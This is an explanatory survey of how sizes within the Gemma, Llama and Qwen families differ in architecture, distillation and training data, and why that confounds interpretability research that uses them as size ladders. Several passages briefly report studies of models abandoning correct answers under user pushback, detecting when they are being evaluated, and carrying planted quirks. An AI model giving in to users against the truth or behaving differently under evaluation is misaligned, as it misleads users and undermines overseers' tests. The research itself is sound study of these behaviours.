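# Open model families as size ladders: how the sizes differ in more than size

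## Why researchers compare models of different sizes

A model family is a set of language models of different sizes that one developer releases under a common name. Google's Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Alibaba's Qwen2.5 runs from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and Meta's Llama 3 line includes models of 1, 3 and 8 billion. These families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained models and examine or alter what happens inside them.

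Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the computations inside it. Many of them use a model family as a size ladder, running the same analysis on models of increasing size and attributing differences in the results to size. This is safe only if the models differ in nothing else, but models in commercial families usually differ in other ways too. A small model may have learned from a larger model's outputs, use another form of attention, or have been trained on different data. Any such difference is a departure. A departure that changes together with size is a confound, because its effect can look just like an effect of size.

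Researchers accept this problem because small models take less computing to study than large ones. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods for locating the mechanism behind a behaviour need a lot of computing and become harder to apply reliably as models grow. They add that most such work stays at around 8 billion parameters or below. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) worked on Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study, but even there they left the two largest models out of the search for mechanisms because of the computing required.

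A typical finding concerns one small model, and it is much more useful if it also holds in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents a case study on GPT-2 small, a model of about 124 million parameters, with the caveat that the observations may not transfer unchanged to larger or more modern designs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers want conclusions about language models in general, but they examine a handful of individual models, each the product of one architecture, one set of starting values and one training dataset, and they have not agreed on what a representative sample would be. A size ladder helps a little with this problem, because researchers can use it to test whether a finding survives a change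 in one property.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the list. Some of these results come from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The rest come from MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately.

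A developer can enlarge a model by adding layers, adding heads or widening the residual stream, in any proportion. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers of 14 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12. Counting each head and each MLP layer as one component, the smaller model has 360 components and the larger has 364, although the parameter count triples. Nearly all of the growth comes from larger components, so researchers who count the components a task needs should not expect that number to follow the parameter count.

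In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, about 300 billion tokens for each Pythia model. Post-training then turns this "base" model into one that follows instructions, commonly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Developers often release both versions.

Two engineering choices recur throughout the literature on size ladders, and the first is how attention heads share keys and values. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from the current and earlier positions, and copies more of the value from positions whose keys match better. Under multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. Under grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads, called a key-value group, share one set of keys and values, which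 saves memory while the model generates text. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so each group contains seven query heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) points out that disabling one shared key-value head disrupts every query head in its group, so the same intervention does more damage in a GQA model than in an MHA model, whatever their sizes.

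The other choice is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, instead of training it from scratch on text alone. Some evidence suggests that distillation affects how easily researchers can interpret a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes experiments on models with deliberately planted quirks, including 96 students that learned their quirks from a teacher. Interpretability methods did worse on the students when student and teacher came from different base models. The experiments did not compare sizes, but they make it plausible that a ladder with distilled models at the bottom and undistilled ones at the top would show a difference in interpretability that size did not cause.

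### How researchers look inside

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task. The usual example is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a candidate circuit, Tigges and colleagues left it intact and replaced the activations in the rest of the model (the numbers its components produce as they process text) with those from a prompt with the names' roles reversed. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

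A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. They usually score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Ablation, which means disabling a component to measure what depends on it, can help test whether the model uses that information.

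Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used both tools to study what happens inside a model that gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates the cases where the model gives in from those where it holds firm. In Qwen2.5-7B the direction scored 0.778, and removing it cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by about a quarter (4.8 percentage points). In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.710, just over the pass mark of 0.70 they had set in advance, and removing it had no detectable effect.

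A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at a time. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to things a person can name. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied a model that sometimes inserted Chinese into its English answers. They traced the problem to a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing that feature stopped it in their example.

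### Three kinds of claim

Researchers ask size ladders to support three kinds of claim, and a departure threatens each in a different way.

A **mechanism claim** holds that the same mechanism exists at every size. Tigges and colleagues make one for Pythia, where they found broadly the same algorithm for the John-and-Mary task in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so researchers can't match mechanisms across models by head number. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond. At minimum, they perform the same function. They may also sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

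Differences other than size do little harm to a claim that models of different sizes share a mechanism, and can even strengthen it. If the same mechanism appears in models that also differ in attention and data, it is robust to those differences too. But if a developer made a small model from a larger one, the small model may have inherited the mechanism, and then the two are not independent evidence.

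This matters because researchers hope to use small models to understand large ones. Shao and colleagues trained a mapping that predicts which components matter in a larger model from those that matter in a smaller one. It worked well from Llama 1B to 3B. On tasks not used to train the mapping, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for how well they preserved the model's behaviour, against 0.38 for circuits located directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for a random mapping. Results were weaker across larger gaps in size and much weaker on Qwen2.5. Aamir and Bin Adil note that the small Llamas derive from the 8B model, while the Qwen2.5 models they used were pretrained separately. This shared origin could account for part of Llama's advantage, but it cannot explain why the results weakened over larger size gaps within Llama.

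A **trend claim** holds that some quantity rises or falls with size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use and reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used more sizes per family and got different results. In Qwen2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, fell to 0.690 at 7B and rose again to 0.754 at 14B. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B. The two studies used largely different model generations, so both sets of measurements may be right. If they are, the trend holds only in particular families, and size is at best part of the explanation.

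A trend across model sizes may not be caused by size, because any other difference that changes along the ladder, gradually or in steps, can also produce one. Larger models also do better at almost everything, so a rising score may only reflect general ability. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) shows one way to address this second problem. The researchers trained adapters that let Qwen2.5 models describe in words what their own activations represent, then compared the results with how well each model described the same topics when simply asked. Topic knowledge levelled off at an intermediate size, while the adapters' performance grew faster, which is better evidence of a gain specific to self-interpretation than a rising curve alone.

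A **threshold claim** is a claim that something appears only above a certain size. Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable capitulation direction below 7B in either Qwen2.5 or Llama. In Qwen2.5 the score jumped from 0.617 at 3B to 0.778 at 7B, but in Llama it rose gradually and crossed the same pass mark at 8B. They therefore claim only that a continuous quantity crossed a pass mark they had set, not that the model changed suddenly. Venkatesh makes a stronger claim, that there is a "phase transition" in how Qwen2.5 recalls facts. Disabling all the attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B and 92.8% in the 7B.

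Threshold claims are the most fragile of the three because they depend on a difference between two neighbouring sizes. If the developer changed anything else between those sizes, the effect would look the same as a threshold. In Venkatesh's case, only one model is below the threshold, so a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-0.5B would explain the result just as well.

### Controlled suites and commercial families

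The clean way to support any of these claims is to use a controlled suite, a size ladder whose models differ, as far as possible, only in size. The training data, the order of that data, the architecture and the training recipe all stay the same. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set out to do this for eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose consistency over "trying to eke out the most performance from each model", so they used the same batch size for every model, although small models conventionally get smaller batches. They also used the same arrangement of attention and MLP layers at every size, although the usual advice is against that arrangement below 6 billion parameters.

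The qualification "as far as possible" matters because the Pythia models differ in more than parameter count. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) incorrectly describe them as varying only in parameter count in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. The learning rate, which sets how large a step each training update takes, falls more than eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while the smaller 410-million-parameter model has 24.

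The developer of a commercial family instead wants each size to perform as well as it can for what it costs to run. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, which describes a set of safety classifiers built from Gemma 2, recommends the 2B version for online use and the 9B and 27B versions for offline work, where a slower response matters less. A uniform training recipe has no value in itself to such a developer. If distillation improves the 2B model but not the 27B, it makes sense to distil only the 2B.

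Researchers still have good reasons to use commercial families. The models are more capable, so researchers can study a wider range of behaviors in them. Tigges and colleagues had to pick tasks simple enough for small models, and they warn that harder tasks may show different trends. A study of how assistants give in to users needs models that behave like assistants, and the Pythia models had no post-training. Commercial families also include larger models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, while the self-interpretation experiments on Qwen2.5 used models with up to 72 billion.

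Researchers can also use existing tools, because developers of commercial families have begun to release sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their models. Training good SAEs for every layer of a model takes substantial resources. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it had to store about 110 petabytes of data for that release, which few academic groups could do. The Qwen Team's release covers seven models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

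These tools also vary between model sizes. In the Gemma release, only the 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and follow features from layer to layer. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 set covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only some layers of the 8B. In the Qwen Team's release, the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B come from the instruction-tuned model and all the others come from base models, so comparing features across the 2B, 9B and 27B also means comparing models before and after post-training.

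## What the developers' documents say about Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Developers describe a model family in technical reports, model cards and configuration files. A technical report is a paper on how the developer built and tested the models. A model card is a short summary that comes with the downloadable weights. The configuration file, also included with the weights, lists the settings that software needs to run the model, such as the number of layers and heads.

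These documents only partly overlap. For Gemma 2, Google gives the amount of training text in both the report and the model card, but leaves distillation out of the card. One constant in the attention formula is in the configuration file but not in the report's table of specifications. A researcher who checks only one document can easily miss ways in which the models in a ladder differ besides size.

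### Gemma 2

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's Gemma Team explains that it trained the 27B model from scratch and the 2B and 9B models by distillation. At each position, the student minimises −Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x), where the sum runs over all tokens x in the vocabulary and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The team believed that small models were still under-trained. It expected distillation to have a similar effect to training on more text than was available, because the teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the single token that came next.

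Google also trained the sizes on different amounts of text, with 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. The model card (Google, 2024) repeats these figures, so someone who read only the card would think the token count was the main difference in training.

Ji (2024), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, states that the 27B Gemma 2 model taught both smaller ones. The report's introduction calls the teacher only "a large language model", though a later explanation of an experiment mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B". A mechanism that appears at all three sizes may therefore have passed from the 27B model to the other two through distillation.

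The 27B model was pretrained without a teacher. For post-training, the team gives one recipe for the whole family, which uses example answers written mostly by a teacher that it describes as a larger model. The instruction-tuned 27B therefore probably learned from a larger model outside the Gemma 2 release.

The architecture also changes between 9B and 27B. In the table below, model width is the length of the residual stream vectors, and head size is the length of each head's query and key vectors.

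| Gemma 2 | 2B | 9B | 27B | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 13 trillion | *Gemma 2*; model card |
| Pretraining method | distillation | distillation | from scratch | *Gemma 2* |
| Teacher | 27B | 27B | none | Ji |
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 | *Gemma 2* |
| Model width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 | *Gemma 2* |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 8 / 4 | 16 / 8 | 32 / 16 | *Gemma 2* |
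| Head size | 256 | 256 | 128 | *Gemma 2* |
| MLP width | 9,216 | 14,336 | 36,864 | half the figures in *Gemma 2* |
| MLP width ÷ model width | 4 | 4 | 8 | calculated |
| Attention scores divided by | √256 | √256 | √144 | configuration files |
| Attention's share of a layer's parameters | 18% | 22% | 10% | calculated |

The MLP widths above are half those in the team's own table, which are 18,432, 28,672 and 73,728. Gemma uses a gated MLP layer, which projects its input into two branches, multiplies them together and projects the result back to the model width. The widths in the report's table include both branches, while the width in the configuration file includes only one. In a user's copy of the 27B model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the configuration file lists an MLP width of 36,864.

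The parameter counts in the report confirm the smaller MLP width, 36,864. In each layer of the 27B model, the attention matrices hold 4,608 × (4,096 + 2,048 + 2,048 + 4,096) parameters, or 56.6 million, and the three MLP matrices hold 3 × 4,608 × 36,864, or 509.6 million. Over 46 layers, with the small normalisation weights included, the total is 26,047,480,320, exactly the reported number of non-embedding parameters. A width of 73,728 would give about 49 billion. The same calculation, with MLP widths of 9,216 and 14,336, exactly reproduces the reported totals for the 2B and 9B models.

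The ratio of MLP width to model width is 4 at 2B and 9B, and 8 at 27B. From 9B to 27B, the team also doubled the number of heads and halved their size, so the query heads of one layer have a combined width of 4,096 in both models. Attention hardly grew as a result. Leaving out embeddings, about 96% of the parameters that the 27B adds to the 9B are in the MLP layers, compared with 76% for the step from 2B to 9B.

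This matters when studying how much attention and MLP layers each contribute to a model's computation. If MLP layers contribute more in the 27B than in the 9B, the most likely reason is that the team gave them a much larger share of the parameters. A 27B model built with the 9B's proportions might not show the same difference.

The last departure is the scaling of attention scores. A head scores a query against a key by taking their dot product and dividing it by a constant, usually the square root of the head size, so that scores do not grow with head size. The 2B and 9B models use this rule. The 27B model has a head size of 128 but divides by √144, where 144 is the model width divided by the number of heads. This makes its scores about 6% smaller than under the usual rule. Training can probably compensate for such a small constant factor, so it is unlikely to explain any difference between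 sizes. But researchers who write their own code for the 27B model and assume the usual rule will compute slightly wrong attention patterns.

Other properties are the same at all three sizes. Each model uses GQA with two query heads to each key-value head. (The team writes this as "num_groups = 2", but its table shows that two is the number of query heads in a group. The 27B has 16 groups per layer.) Each also has tied embeddings, a context of 8,192 tokens and layers that alternate between attention over the whole context and attention over the last 4,096 tokens.

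The 2B and 9B models are therefore a fairly well-matched pair. They were distilled from the same teacher and have the same head size and MLP ratio. The 9B was trained on four times as much text but has about 3.5 times as many parameters, so the amount of text per parameter was similar (roughly 770 tokens for the 2B and 870 for the 9B). The 27B differs from the 9B in training method, head size, MLP ratio and scaling constant, and it was trained on only about 480 tokens per parameter.

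### Gemma 1, 3 and 4

The first Gemma release had two sizes, which used different forms of attention. The Gemma Team reports in *Gemma* (2024) that the 7B model uses multi-head attention, with 16 query heads and 16 key-value heads per layer. The 2B model uses multi-query attention, in which all eight query heads share a single key-value head. The team chose it after its own tests suggested that it worked well at small scale. Both models have a head size of 256, and their parameter counts imply an MLP width of eight times the model width. The team trained the 2B on 3 trillion tokens and the 7B on 6 trillion.

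In Gemma 1, the small model shares keys and values and the large one does not, while Llama 2 has the opposite arrangement. By Venkatesh's argument about shared key-value heads, the same ablation would make the small model look more fragile in Gemma 1 and the large model look more fragile in Llama 2.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation at all four sizes it covers, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. It does not cover the 270M. Distilling all four removes the break in training method between 9B and 27B that makes Gemma 2's sizes awkward to compare. The 27B's teacher was presumably a model outside the open family, which has nothing larger. The objective also differs slightly from Gemma 2's. For each position, the Gemma Team sampled 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, set the teacher's probability for all other tokens to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. A Gemma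 3 student therefore learned only from the sampled tokens, most of which were likely under the teacher's distribution.

Most of the remaining differences are between the 1B model and the three larger ones. The 4B, 12B and 27B share one frozen vision encoder, a separate network of 417 million parameters that turns images into tokens, and the 1B has none. The team pretrained all four models on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended all but the 1B to 128,000 at the end of pretraining. The team also says that its token counts include a mix of images and text, so it presumably trained the 1B only on text and the others on both.

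Gemma 3's 1B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. That is about 1,000 tokens per parameter for both the 4B and the 12B, and about half that for the 27B. The 4B and 12B are the best-matched pair in the report for comparing text processing, because they also share the teacher-based objective, the vision encoder and the context length.

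Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, is the furthest from being a set of similar models in different sizes. Its five versions are E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the numbers in these names don't all measure the same thing, and that the models also work in different ways.

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". The parameter counts in these names exclude the models' per-layer embeddings, which are extra tables that give each layer information about the tokens. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters and about 5 billion in total. Its per-layer embeddings have 2.34 billion parameters, more than its attention and MLP weights combined (1.87 billion). The three larger models have no per-layer embeddings.

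The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks and the model uses only a few of them for any one token. Of its 26 billion parameters, only 3.8 billion are active for a given token. Counting from the smallest, it is fourth in the family by total parameters and second by active parameters, below E4B. The shape of any curve of a property against size therefore depends on which count the researcher uses.

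The attention layers differ too. In the three larger models, the layers that attend to the whole context reuse keys as values, so a head copies the same vector it uses for matching. E2B and E4B keep keys and values separate and save memory instead by sharing them between layers. The team gives the sharing ratios as 20/35 for E2B and 18/42 for E4B, which appears to mean that 20 of E2B's 35 layers reuse keys and values computed by another layer. If so, changing one layer's keys and values in the small models may affect several layers, while changing a key in the whole-context layers of the larger models also changes what the head copies. The same ablation would then not be quite comparable between the small and large models.

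The models also differ in how they handle images and sound. E2B and E4B have a vision encoder of 150 million parameters, and the 26B-A4B and 31B have one of 550 million. The 12B has no vision encoder and feeds image patches and raw audio into the language model through simple projections. Only E2B, E4B and the 12B were pretrained on audio.

The team says it trained Gemma 4 much as it trained Gemma 3, but it does not say whether this includes distillation. It describes the 12B as trained from scratch, but it does so in a passage about dropping the encoders and may mean only that the 12B did not start from an earlier model's weights. The report gives the widths and layer counts of the vision encoders but not of the language models, and it does not include token counts. The configuration file lists the head size of the 31B.

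### Llama

Llama 2 is simpler, and its documentation is better in that it gives the learning rate for each size. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four sizes, 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B. All four were trained on 2 trillion tokens of the same new mix of public data, in sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens. The 7B and 13B use multi-head attention (MHA), while the 34B and 70B use grouped-query attention (GQA). The learning rate also changes between 13B and 34B, halving from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

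Meta did not release the 34B Llama 2 model because it had not had time to test it sufficiently for harmful behaviour. The 70B is therefore the only public size with GQA and the lower learning rate, and it is more than five times as large as the next model down. If the 70B works differently inside from the smaller models, nobody can tell from the public models whether size, attention or learning rate is responsible. The 34B also has GQA, so with it researchers could at least have checked whether the difference was already there at 34B or grew between 34B and 70B.

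The larger models use GQA to save memory. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and Touvron and colleagues explain that this memory becomes a bottleneck in larger models. They also wanted more than one key-value head per layer, so that they could split the heads among the eight GPUs on which they ran their largest models. A developer who adopts GQA for these reasons will adopt it at large sizes first, so the link between size and attention type is likely to appear in other families too.

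The 70B's MLP layers may also be wider, relative to its model width, than those of the 7B and 13B. In the experiment behind the choice of GQA, which used 30B models, Touvron and colleagues widened the MLP layers of the GQA version by a factor of 1.3 to make up for the parameters that sharing removed. The configuration files would show whether they did the same for the released 70B.

The 7B and 13B are the best-matched pair in Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper shows no difference between them in data, token count, context length, attention type or learning rate. But because every size was trained on the same number of tokens, the 7B saw nearly twice as many tokens per parameter as the 13B, and ten times as many as the 70B. A developer can't keep both the token count and the tokens per parameter constant across sizes.

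Meta released the third generation of Llama in stages. The 8B and 70B came out in April 2024. Llama 3.1 followed in July with new versions of both and a 405B, and Llama 3.2 later added the 1B and 3B. A "Llama 3 ladder" can therefore contain models from different releases, and two models with the same size in their name can differ. For instance, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists long context as a feature of the July 8B but not the April 8B.

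| Llama | Attention | Pretraining | Other departures | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B | MHA | 2 trillion tokens | learning rate 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 34B (unreleased) | GQA | 2 trillion tokens | learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | GQA | 2 trillion tokens | learning rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | GQA | corpus of about 15 trillion tokens | post-training drew on the 405B | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
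| Llama 3.1 405B | GQA | 15.6 trillion tokens | close to the compute-optimal size | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | GQA | outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets | made by pruning | Meta's Llama 3.2 model card |

According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, all the Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B use GQA "with eight heads". This almost certainly means eight key-value heads, the number Touvron and colleagues chose for Llama 2. Small and large models in this generation therefore no longer differ in whether they use GQA, but they can still differ in how many query heads share each key-value head. If the larger models have more query heads but still only eight key-value heads, disabling one key-value head affects more query heads in those models.

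Meta chose 405B parameters as approximately the best size for its computing budget. It trained the smaller models for much longer than that criterion would suggest, because a small model trained on more text performs better for the same amount of computing in use. The 405B model was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. If the 8B model was trained on the whole corpus, it had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

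Meta also used the 405B to improve the smaller models during post-training. The paper describes ordinary next-token pretraining for the base models, so a researcher who finds that the 8B, 70B and 405B assistants share some internal feature should check whether the base models have it too.

Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the trained network, and then training the results with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. The sizes that researchers use most often because they fit on modest hardware (1B, 3B and 8B) are therefore one model trained on text and two smaller ones made from it. Gemma 2's student models began as separate networks, whereas the pruned Llama models began with weights that the 8B had already learned.

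### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen family moved to GQA over two generations. In Qwen1.5, only the 32B and 110B models used it, so the form of attention changed with size in the same direction as in Llama 2. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, adopted GQA for every size and trained every dense model by next-token prediction, so none of these base models was distilled from a teacher. Their architecture table shows that several other features change with size.

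| Qwen2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 12 trillion | 7 trillion | 7 trillion | 7 trillion | Yang and colleagues |
| Layers | 24 | 28 | 28 | 80 | Yang and colleagues |
| Model width | 896 | 1,536 | 3,584 | 8,192 | Yang and colleagues |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 14 / 2 | 12 / 2 | 28 / 4 | 64 / 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Query heads per key-value group | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | calculated |
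| Head size | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 | Yang and colleagues |
| MLP width | 4,864 | 8,960 | 18,944 | 29,568 | Yang and colleagues |
| MLP width ÷ model width | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | calculated |
| Attention's share of a layer's parameters | 12% | 12% | 13% | 17% | calculated |
| Tied embeddings | yes | yes | no | no | Yang and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues count one branch of Qwen2's gated MLP when they report its width, while the Gemma Team counts both. Parameter totals calculated from the Qwen2 widths match the models' names, from 0.49 billion for the smallest to 72.7 billion for the largest. Comparing the MLP ratios of Qwen2 and Gemma 2 therefore requires halving the figures in the Gemma report. Gemma 2 9B has narrower MLP layers relative to model width than Qwen2-7B (a ratio of 4 against 5.3), although the unhalved figure gives a ratio of 8.

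The smallest Qwen2 model, the 0.5B, has attention heads half the size of the others' and is the only one pretrained on 12 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues first assembled 7 trillion tokens, then relaxed their quality threshold to reach 12 trillion. A model trained on the 12 trillion was not much better, so to save computing they used the higher-quality 7 trillion for the larger models. In their introduction, they say that they pretrained all the models on a dataset of over 7 trillion tokens. They mention the exception only in the section on pretraining data and in the last row of their table.

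The 0.5B therefore saw more text than the 1.5B, and text of lower average quality. If it knows less or processes text differently, its size is only one possible reason. Venkatesh found his threshold for recalling facts between these two sizes, but in Qwen2.5, the next generation. Qwen2.5-0.5B has as many layers and heads as Qwen2-0.5B, but the Qwen2 report does not show whether its training data also differed from that of the larger sizes.

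Of the neighboring sizes in Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B differ least in ways other than size. They have the same number of layers, head size and amount of training data, and similar MLP ratios. The main difference besides size is that the 1.5B ties its embeddings, using one matrix both to read tokens in and to score the next token, while the 7B uses a separate matrix for each. This could affect results that depend on how the model turns its final activations into a prediction. For most of what happens in the middle layers, the pair is about as close to a size-only comparison as a commercial family offers.

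From Qwen's 7B model to its 72B model, the number of layers rises from 28 to 80 and the relative width of the MLP layers falls by about a third. Attention's share of each layer's parameters rises from 13% to 17%, whereas in Gemma 2 it falls from 22% to 10% between 9B and 27B. A study that used both families to test whether large models rely more on their MLP layers could get opposite answers from them for this reason alone.

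Qwen2 also includes a mixture-of-experts model, 57B-A14B, which has 57 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active for each token. Yang and colleagues initialized it from the 7B model. They copied the 7B's MLP layers many times, shuffled the copies and cut them into smaller experts, then replaced half of each expert's parameters with random values. They trained the result on a further 4.5 trillion tokens. The 57B has the same width, layer count and head counts as the 7B, so a circuit that occurs in both may have come from the 7B. The 57B is therefore better treated as a model derived from the 7B than as an intermediate size between the 7B and the 72B.

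The context length used in training is almost the same across model sizes. Yang and colleagues began with sequences of 4,096 tokens, moved to 32,768 in the last phase of pretraining, and used a rescaling method to let the models handle up to 131,072. The context limits Alibaba advertises still differ by size. Researchers who test models on long texts should not take these limits to reflect differences in the length of the training sequences.

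In Qwen2.5 the sizes are more closely spaced, with a 14B between the 7B and the 72B. *Qwen2.5-1M* is a version of the 7B and 14B models for very long texts, and according to *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) it keeps the Qwen2.5 architecture. The 14B has 48 layers, each with 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads, while the 7B has 28 layers. Neither has tied embeddings. Each key-value head is shared by seven query heads in the 7B and five in the 14B. In an experiment that disables one key-value head at a time, the 14B would lose 5 of the 40 query heads in a layer each time, against 7 of 28 in the 7B, and could look more robust for that reason.

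These details change from one generation to the next. Within two releases, Gemma went from two forms of attention to one, and from distilling some sizes to distilling all of them. Qwen changed its attention at most sizes in a single release. Researchers who use Qwen3 or Qwen3.5 need to check head size, MLP width, embedding tying and training data again for each size, starting with the configuration files.

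### What the documents leave out

A model's configuration file specifies almost all of its architecture, because software needs those details to run the model. No similar record exists for training, so if a developer doesn't document how it trained a particular size, there is no simple way to work it out from the weights.

The largest gap in the documents is the data mixture for each size. The Gemma Team says it trained the three Gemma 2 models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and scientific articles, and chose the final mixture by experiment. It does not give the proportions or say whether they were the same at each size. The 2B model's 2 trillion tokens could be a random sample of the 27B's 13 trillion, or they could be the best part of it, in which case the 2B would have trained on a higher share of good text, and perhaps of code.

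For Gemma 1, the team also says it changed the mixture during training to give more weight to relevant, high-quality data towards the end. It ran its experiments on the mixture at both 2B and 7B, which leaves open whether it settled on one mixture or two. For Gemma 3, it describes extra steps that reweight the data by quality and balance the languages, again without separate figures for each size. The most specific statement about any Gemma generation is about audio in Gemma 4, a type of input that many interpretability studies never use.

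Meta discloses more about Llama 3. Its final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in several languages, but Meta gives only this one set of proportions for the whole family. The 405B paper reports that adding a small amount of mathematical data at the end of pretraining improved the 8B model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 24% but barely changed the 405B's. A developer who wants the best model at each size therefore has an incentive to give the small one more of this data.

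Yang and colleagues state which Qwen2 model was trained on which dataset, the clearest account of a data difference between sizes in the three families, but they don't give the proportions of each kind of text. The 12-trillion-token set was made by relaxing a quality threshold, which lets in more of some kinds of text than others, so it probably contains a different balance of web pages, code and mathematics from the 7-trillion-token set. As with earlier Qwen models, they also mixed instruction data into pretraining, so the Qwen2 base models had already been trained on examples of instructions before post-training.

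Learning rates are also often omitted. Touvron and colleagues give them for every size of Llama 2, but the pretraining sections for Gemma 1, 2 and 3 and for Qwen2 include neither learning rates nor batch sizes. Developers normally adjust both with model size, and even Pythia's developers adjusted the learning rate, so both probably vary across the Gemma and Qwen2 sizes too.

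## Experiments on grouped-query attention

Researchers may never learn the data mixture or learning rate used to train a model of a given size, but its configuration file always shows which form of attention it uses. Some effects of that choice on an interpretability experiment can be worked out from the equations alone. Measuring the others requires models that differ only in attention, and developers who train such models usually compare only their benchmark scores.

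### What the heads in a group share

Under multi-head attention (MHA), head i multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices of its own to get its queries Qᵢ, keys Kᵢ and values Vᵢ. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the equations for the Llama architecture. Leaving aside the mask that hides later tokens, the head's output is

Oᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

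where d is the head size. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. Each head's output then passes through that head's own part of an output matrix and into the residual stream.

Under grouped-query attention (GQA), a layer with h query heads has only k key-value heads, so r = h/k query heads share each one:

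Oᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

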